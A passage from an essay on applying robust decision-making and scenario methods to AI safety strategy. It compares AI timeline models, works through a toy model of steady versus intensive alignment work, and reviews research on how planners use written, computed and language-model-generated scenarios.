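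Other differences between models lie in which equations they include, and an ensemble can contain only futures that its model's equations can produce. Kwa's model has no equations for AI's research taste setting off a second acceleration, or for an economic boom that pays for more computing power, so sampling every parameter a million times would never produce a future in which either happens.

The running example has such a gap too. It assumes that safety researchers work at the same pace until the deadline, though AI that speeds up other research would presumably speed up theirs. Suppose AI doubles the pace of safety work during the last quarter of the timeline. *T* calendar years then yield 1.25*T* years of work under the steady strategy and 2.5*T* under the intensive one. With the original ranges, the steady strategy's failure rate falls from 50 to 40 percent and the intensive strategy's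 falls from 25 to 20 percent. Both strategies look safer only because of the added assumption, not because any value of *T* or *D* has changed, and someone who doubts that AI will help with alignment would leave that assumption out.

Running several models lets a planner find out whether such differences affect the decision. The developer could take one range for *T* of 0 to 10 years, from Kwa's statement, and another of 0 to 23 years, which runs to 2049, the late end of the AI Futures Model's swing. The best option differs between the two ranges only when options are judged by average cost, so the developer needs to resolve the dispute about growth curves only if it uses that score. A weighted mixture of the two models would have given a single answer and hidden this difference.

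Agreement between models is reassuring only if the models are independent. Kwa's model produces dates in the early 2030s without using time horizons or superexponential growth, and he concludes that the AI Futures Model's findings are fairly robust to simplification. This gives the dates some support, since a result that holds after 25 parameters are removed does not depend on their details. But he based his model on the AI Futures Model and drew his inputs partly from the same small circle of forecasters. Sarma and colleagues observe that few people build such models, that hardly anyone has tried to replicate them independently, and that the field needs competing models with different structural assumptions. They want dedicated teams to construct futures in which the leading forecasts fail, much as RDM searches for futures in which a strategy fails.

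A set of models built only by people who expect AI soon would still have the same fault as a set of scenarios written by them.

### Proposals to apply RDM to AI

Sarma and colleagues come close to recommending RDM without naming it. They advise officials to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around", and they warn that the outputs of the models behind them "remain highly sensitive to input assumptions". They also explain that officials often ignore forecasts because knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance is little help in judging whether a particular policy would change that figure. They therefore ask for conditional forecasts, which say how timelines would differ under different investments or agreements. A model with policy levers would supply these.

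Max Reddel argues directly for the method in *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-article series from about 2023 for AI governance researchers. He proposes an agent-based model, which simulates developers, regulators and the public as they each follow their own rules and react to one another. A search algorithm would look for combinations of policies that no other combination beats on every goal, and the analyst would test these over tens of thousands of futures. Reddel warns against using a standard economic model that assumes stable markets and perfect foresight, because a rapid advance in AI might involve panic and surprise.

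Such a model could include how governments and companies react, which the timeline models leave out. But the modeller would need a rule for every actor, even where the participants in RAND's exercises disagreed. Reddel calls his outline of the modelling very rough and preliminary and gives no results.

The 2026 LessWrong proposal still reported no known work of this kind, and there seems to have been no completed RDM study of an AI strategy since then. The proposal also warns that if several policy institutes adapted the same base model, their mistakes would become more alike, whereas institutes that plan separately tend to make different ones. A questionable range in a shared model could mislead most of the field instead of a single planning team, though many more people would also have a reason to check it.

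A first study could be done without simulating the whole world. The developer could take *T* from two or three existing timeline models, add a separate range for deliberate delay, divide alignment difficulty into a handful of categories, and compare a few strategies, including one that stops AI development. The weakest part would be the rule for how much safety work achieves in each category, because there are no records from which to estimate it.

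## How people use written and computed scenarios, and how the two are combined

A developer that completed such a study would still have to explain it to board members and officials who had never worked with the model. If they misunderstood the boxes, or interpreted them to fit what they already believed, the algorithm's care in finding them would make little difference. Researchers have tested how people use scenarios in decisions about fisheries, transport and production, so the results apply only indirectly to AI strategy.

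### What readers understand and choose

In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments on the output of scenario discovery to learn what users think of rotated boxes, which limit a combination of parameters such as *D* − *T*. Participants liked the gains in accuracy and simplicity, but mainly when the combined parameters were conceptually similar.

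Uncertain Futures, an online guide to such methods, describes a version of PRIM that rotates only within groups of similar parameters. The analyst has to say which parameters are similar, which can be harder than it looks. For example, *T* and *D* are both measured in years, but only *T* is calendar time.

Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts about scenarios chosen by qualitative and by quantitative methods. The experts found the qualitative scenarios easier to understand and most useful for scoping, the early stage of deciding what a problem includes. They thought the quantitative ones held more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and making choices. The finding that qualitative scenarios are easier to understand is more credible because one of the researchers, Robert Lempert, helped develop scenario discovery, a quantitative method. However, the interviews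 recorded what experts considered useful, and people can misread a chart they find useful.

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a hypothetical fishery, using a computer tool to explore many options. The tool presented the future as scenarios to one group and as forecasts to the other. Andrew Parker, a co-author, described the options in a talk reported in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). Participants could choose from 79 combinations of policies. The researchers had identified 18 with relatively high expected value (the average result weighted by probability), and five of those also performed well over a wide range of futures.

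The two groups explored the options in similar ways, and equal numbers found strategies with high expected value. The scenario group chose the five robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because its members paid more attention to worst-case futures. Members of the forecast group were more likely to say they had pictured a single future and planned for it. Only the forecast group had concrete probabilities, and these didn't seem to help them.

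This is good evidence that the format of a display can change a decision. It doesn't establish that scenarios help people think of new strategies, because the difference Gong and colleagues report is in which strategies people chose. The project's plan, Columbia University's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, proposed to measure whether participants would discover an adaptive strategy missing from their opening menu. RDM also relies on people thinking of new strategies, as when the developer thought of stopping payment once alignment was done. Because the study compared scenarios with forecasts, it also can't show whether computed scenarios work better than written ones.

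Focusing more on worst cases would not necessarily lead an AI developer to do more safety work. With *T* and *D* between 0 and 20 years, the steady strategy costs at most 30 units, while the intensive strategy can cost almost 40 when it fails after nearly ten years of extra spending. A developer who wants to minimize the worst cost will therefore choose steady work, although one who wants to minimize the worst regret will choose intensive work.

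### Confidence and agreement

Two earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether scenarios make people more or less confident in their forecasts. After using scenarios, business students widened the ranges around their forecasts, while psychology undergraduates became more confident in their forecasts of such things as world population 50 years ahead. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied the question with people who do this kind of planning professionally. In three workshops at American transport agencies, executives, planners and other experts judged real investments over a 30-year horizon. Each expert studied one scenario, judged the investments in it, and then heard how the same investments fared in the other scenarios.

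At an ocean port, experts changed about 70 percent of their judgments over the day, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. The changes tended to follow the scenario an expert had studied. Of the judgments that changed after a single scenario in which the investment was useful, 63 percent became more favourable, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgments. Experts who were certain beforehand changed their judgments about half as often as average.

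The result is somewhat circular because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful. The workshops also had no control group, so a day of discussion alone might have changed some minds. Still, the result suggests a risk in giving people only one scenario each. If one group of officials read only The Plateau and another read only Take-off, they might judge the same AI policy differently, and whoever assigned the reading would have influenced both groups.

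In the third workshop, the share of cases in which 27 experts chose the least flexible way of investing fell from 65 to 50 percent after they saw several scenarios. RDM's developers hope for this kind of shift towards flexibility, though the least flexible option remained the most popular.

Scenarios can also make judgment worse. In the experiment reported in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, some participants forecast demand for a product from past sales alone, while others also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario. The participants who received scenarios made less accurate forecasts, and their production decisions were further from the best available. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, reports that the order of scenarios also matters. People who see an optimistic story after a pessimistic one, or the reverse, tend to adjust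 their forecasts to greater extremes than people who see only one story.

These results are compatible with the fishery experiment if the usefulness of scenarios depends on how good the alternative is. Past sales can be a decent guide to next month's sales, and a dramatic story may distract forecasters from them. AI planners have no comparable record, so a story has less to distract them from. The effect of order is a bigger concern for them, because anyone who presents several futures has to put one first.

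Agreement is harder to study in a laboratory, but the debate over terrorism insurance gives one example. RAND's discovered scenario showed how compensation for uninsured losses and the probability of a large attack affected the answer. *A New Decision Science for Complex Systems* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2015) reports that a supporter of the programme cited the study on the Senate floor and that opponents called it "insidious". The paper concludes that the study usefully informed the debate. That may be true, but the study did not bring the two sides to agreement.

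*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, suggested studying how different scenario formats affect the people who receive forecasts, and whether the presenter's perceived intentions matter. In a good experiment, officials would receive the same ensemble as boxes, as stories or as both. They would then state when a strategy fails, choose a strategy, and try to agree with someone who had chosen differently.

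### Why detail makes a story persuasive

The main psychological objection to written scenarios is that detailed stories seem more likely than they are, because of the conjunction fallacy that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described. In his talk, Parker gave the example of a hot, urbanised future, which may feel more real, and so more likely, than a hot future or an urbanised one.

The developer's ensemble shows how quickly detail lowers a story's probability. If every combination of *T* and *D* from 0 to 20 years were equally likely, the box *T* ≤ 12, *D* ≥ 8 would have a probability of 36 percent. A story with a timeline of four to six years and seven to nine years of alignment work would have a probability of 1 percent. Adding a rival company, a stolen model and a presidential decision would lower it further.

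Granger Morgan and David Keith applied this objection to energy scenarios in 2008. They added that a detailed storyline makes it harder to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome, which may do more harm than the inflated probability. Someone who has absorbed a story in which a race with China leaves alignment unfinished may assume that preventing the race would solve the problem. But alignment could also be left unfinished at a company with no rivals, because its managers underestimated the work.

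Scenario planners say they write stories to reveal consequences and make no claim about probability. *New Methods for Crafting Locally Decision-Relevant Scenarios* describes the purpose as getting people to consider more futures, see the world from other points of view and take inconvenient possibilities seriously. National Grid, the British network company, has said that it does not attach probabilities to its scenarios. But *The Scenario Culture* (2019), which quotes that policy, observes that decision-makers will inevitably want to know roughly how likely each scenario is. If the writer doesn't tell them, they will probably guess, perhaps from how vivid each story is, or treat all the stories as equally likely.

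The reply is convincing for finding flaws in a plan. The writers who noticed that a pause needed verification technology learned something true about the plan, regardless of how likely their story was. The reply is much weaker for deciding how much to spend, because the right amount depends on how likely the danger is.

It is uncertain how strongly the fallacy affects people who plan with scenarios. Parker said that such effects had been "largely under-studied within the context of scenarios", partly because the people who make these decisions are few and their time is expensive. The fallacy can also affect how people judge computed scenarios. The purest box in the renewable energy study combined six conditions and contained about 5 percent of the futures, but an analyst could make it seem much more common by giving it a memorable name.

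### Writing a story for each box

Many planners combine the two methods, using computation to find the futures and stories to explain them. The most direct way is to write a narrative for each discovered box:

1. Analysts run the strategies over the ensemble and find a box that describes the failures.
2. They pick one future inside the box.
3. They write an account of how that future comes about and what happens to the strategy in it.
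4. They check the account against the model's results.
5. They give the scenario a name.

The second step can undo much of the work of the first. The box *T* ≤ 12, *D* ≥ 8 describes where steady work fails, but it contains three kinds of future:

| Share of the box | Example | What happens | Lesson a reader might draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | *T* = 6, *D* = 14 | Both strategies fail | Extra spending is wasted |
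| 36% | *T* = 10, *D* = 14 | Only intensive work succeeds | Extra spending is essential |
| 6% | *T* = 11, *D* = 9 | Both strategies succeed | Extra spending is unnecessary |

The example in the first row is the exact centre of the box, so an analyst who picked it as the most typical future would write a story against intensive work, while one who picked the second example would write a story in favour of it. Both stories would be consistent with the box and the model. The developer could avoid presenting only one side by publishing a story for each row along with the row's share, which would also show readers that one danger can arise in several ways.

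Naming scenarios also involves judgment. Lempert (2016), in *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV*, describes four scenarios that emerged from the Colorado River study, defined by the river's average flow over 50 years and its flow in the driest eight-year period. One is called Business as Usual, two are called Adaptive, and one, in which the adaptive strategies fail, is called Transformative. These names describe what planners should do, whereas Below Historical Streamflow, another name in Lempert's slides, describes the river. A state that opposed drastic reform might more readily accept a name that describes the river, even if the scenario were defined by the same numbers.

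A name can also hide the definition of failure. In *Coasting*, a simulation study that used PRIM, Ecological Failure means that the environment loses more than 25 percent of its attractiveness, and Economic Failure means that the number of businesses falls by 75 percent. *Coasting* states both thresholds, but someone who heard only the names would not guess that the economic threshold is three times as high.

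Planners can organise a long plan around a named scenario. In the lower Colorado basin, one proposed path for the scenario called Below Historical Streamflow needed no new measures by 2020, then measures yielding 1.9 million acre-feet of water by 2030 and 3.9 million by 2060. A second path was the same until 2040, after which planners could prepare for a different scenario if conditions on the river had changed their expectations. An AI developer with an adaptive strategy could likewise specify in advance what evidence would make it change pace.

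### Picking a few futures from many

Planners sometimes can't test a strategy in every future, because designing a good response to even one takes a lot of work. They then need a small set of futures that represents the ensemble. In 2016, Henrik Carlsen and colleagues proposed a method for choosing this set that combines vulnerability (where plans fail) with diversity (how much the chosen futures differ).

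Lempert describes how a study of African dams and power systems used diversity analysis. The team wanted to choose six of 121 climate projections for seven river basins. There were about 3.8 billion possible sets, so a computer searched for ones that met the team's criteria. The set had to include extreme rainfall for each basin, extreme rainfall in several basins at once, one projection near the average, and a good number of projections from newer climate models.

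The search produced 31 suitable sets. The team chose one that included a future in which many basins were very wet at the same time, even though this meant leaving out a low-emissions future. It expected any of the 31 to lead to similar results. This is plausible because they all met the same criteria, but testing it would require repeating the later analysis with a few of the others.

So the computer chose the futures, and people chose how many there would be, what counted as diverse and which criterion to sacrifice. These decisions can determine the verdict. Suppose the developer wants four futures and asks only for diversity in *T* and *D*. The search will pick futures near the corners of the square:

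| Future | Cost, steady | Cost, intensive |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1, *D* = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *T* = 1, *D* = 19 | 30 | 31 |
| *T* = 19, *D* = 1 | 0 | 19 |
| *T* = 19, *D* = 19 | 0 | 19 |

Steady work costs less in all four corner futures, and each strategy fails in one of them. But in the full ensemble, intensive work prevents half of steady work's failures. The futures where it does so all lie between *D* = *T* and *D* = 2*T*, so the corners include none of them. Adding one of these futures, with *T* at 10 and *D* at 15, gives steady work a regret of 20. The maximum regret for intensive work is 19, so the minimax-regret choice becomes intensive work.

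This is a good argument for including vulnerability in the search. The developer could first group the futures by which strategies succeed in them, then look for diverse examples within each group. It should not use the number of failures in the chosen set to estimate how common failure is, because the set was selected for variety.

### Storylines for people with different stakes

A box describes the conditions for one kind of failure, usually from one party's point of view. Hadjimichael (2026), in *Exploratory Modeling for Understanding Water Scarcity in Coupled Human-Natural Systems*, looks for storylines that involve several parties. She studies the Upper Colorado basin, where the state's water allocation model can track individual users across hundreds of thousands of simulated futures with different climates, demands and other stresses.

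Unlike ordinary scenario writers, Hadjimichael first simulates the futures and calculates how each water user fares. She then uses sensitivity analysis to find which stresses account for the shortages, and only afterwards identifies the storylines worth describing. In the same future, users can fare very differently depending on their water rights and their place in the network of canals and reservoirs. The most important stress also differs between users, and for a single user it can change with the severity of the shortage. For example, a farmer's slight shortages might come mainly from rising demand, and severe ones mainly from drought.

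A planner who relied on one story about "the drought" would miss this. But the analyst must again choose whose shortages to follow, how severe a shortage must be to count, and which interactions are important enough to include. Hadjimichael concludes that no single measure captures all the system's responses, so the choice of measures can change which storylines stand out.

*Simulation-Based Generation and Analysis of Multidimensional Future Scenarios with Time Series Clustering* groups simulated futures by how several outcomes develop over time. This could suit AI strategy, where a slow loss of control and a sudden one might lead to the same outcome but call for different preparations. The analyst would have to decide when two paths are similar enough to describe with one story. According to the paper, few researchers evaluate scenarios after generating them.

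An AI version of storyline discovery would track how the same futures affect developers, governments and the public. A pause in development might save a safety team's plan, ruin a small company, and help or hurt a government depending on whether its rival also paused. But no model of AI development has the standing that the state's water model has in Colorado.

### Stories from language models

A planning team could ask a language model for a thousand scenarios and have them the same day. These stories cover the possible futures differently from a computed ensemble, though they may look like one.

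A language model writes by repeatedly sampling the next piece of text from probabilities that depend on the prompt and on patterns in its training text. A thousand stories from one prompt are therefore a thousand samples from the same distribution, and familiar plots will tend to recur. The batch resembles a Monte Carlo forecast, except that nobody has stated the probabilities. If 700 of the stories include an arms race, that share reflects the model and the prompt, and is no reason to put the chance of an arms race at 70 percent.

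If one story in 200 has a timeline longer than 30 years, a batch of 100 stories has about a 61 percent chance of containing none. A Latin hypercube sample of 100 futures, with *T* from 0 to 40 years, would always contain 25 timelines that long. The developer could ask for long timelines in the prompt, but only if somebody had already thought of them.

A language model's scenarios can include things that a computed model's equations leave out, such as the verification technology a pause in AI development would need, because people have written about them. These scenarios could therefore widen the list of things that might go wrong, even though they cover the range of timelines badly.

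A team can test whether generating more stories reveals new causes of failure by listing each distinct cause in the first hundred, then rewording the prompt, trying another language model and counting the causes that each new batch adds. If the list stops growing early, the later stories only repeat causes already found. Agreement between two language models would be weak evidence that the list is complete, since their training texts may overlap heavily and may include *AI 2027* and similar scenarios.

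One way to combine the two approaches is to sample *T* and *D* first and then ask a language model for a story that fits each pair. This guarantees the spread of timelines, but the model still supplies the explanations, and it may use the same chip shortage to explain every 35-year timeline. Someone also has to check that the stories follow the rules of the computed model, which rule out, for example, a story in which steady work finishes on time when *T* is 5 and *D* is 8. Nobody will read a thousand stories closely, so someone has to choose a few to show officials, and all of these will be fluent and full of the detail that makes a future seem likely.

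It is safer to treat the stories as suggestions for what the model should include. If several stories end in failure because a developer can't tell whether alignment is finished, the analysts can add a parameter for how often the developer's tests give a false pass, then rerun the strategies. They would still have to decide which suggestions are credible and what range of values to give each new parameter.
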